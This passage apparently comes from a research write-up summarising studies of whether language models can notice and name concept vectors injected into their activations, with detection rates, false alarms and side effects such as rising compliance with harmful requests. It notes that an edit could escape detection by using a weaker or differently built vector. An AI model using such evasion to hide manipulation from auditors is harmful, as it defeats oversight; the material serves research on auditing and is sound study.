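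Noticing an injection is also easier than identifying it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models could detect that something was wrong even when they couldn't reliably name the concept. They often guessed common, concrete words such as "apple". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) attributes the ability to notice injections mostly to the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

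In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report when a concept vector had been added at a single token, the last one in the prompt, about two thirds of the way through the model's layers. On 121 concepts not used in training, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the edits and named 71.2% of the concepts, with no false alarms. Before training, it had detected 7.9%. The weakest trained model detected 43.3%.

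In Gemma 2 9B, detection also worked for edits at the first token (88%) and at a middle token (93%), with false alarms in 6% and 4% of clean trials. An edit at the first token can reach the model's report only through the cache, so these results are further evidence for that route.

The trained models recognise certain directions rather than edits in general. Gemma detected almost none of the vectors that differed greatly from those used in training, and none of the random vectors. Detection was also close to zero at strengths below 1. Someone could therefore hide an edit by using a weaker vector or building it differently.

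The training also damages the models. Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, and Qwen 2.5 32B's compliance with harmful requests rose from 1% to 23%, even without steering. All five models tested on factual questions became easier to steer toward a wrong answer. An auditor can't avoid this damage by giving the transcript to a separately trained copy, because that copy would compute its own activations from the text, without the edit.
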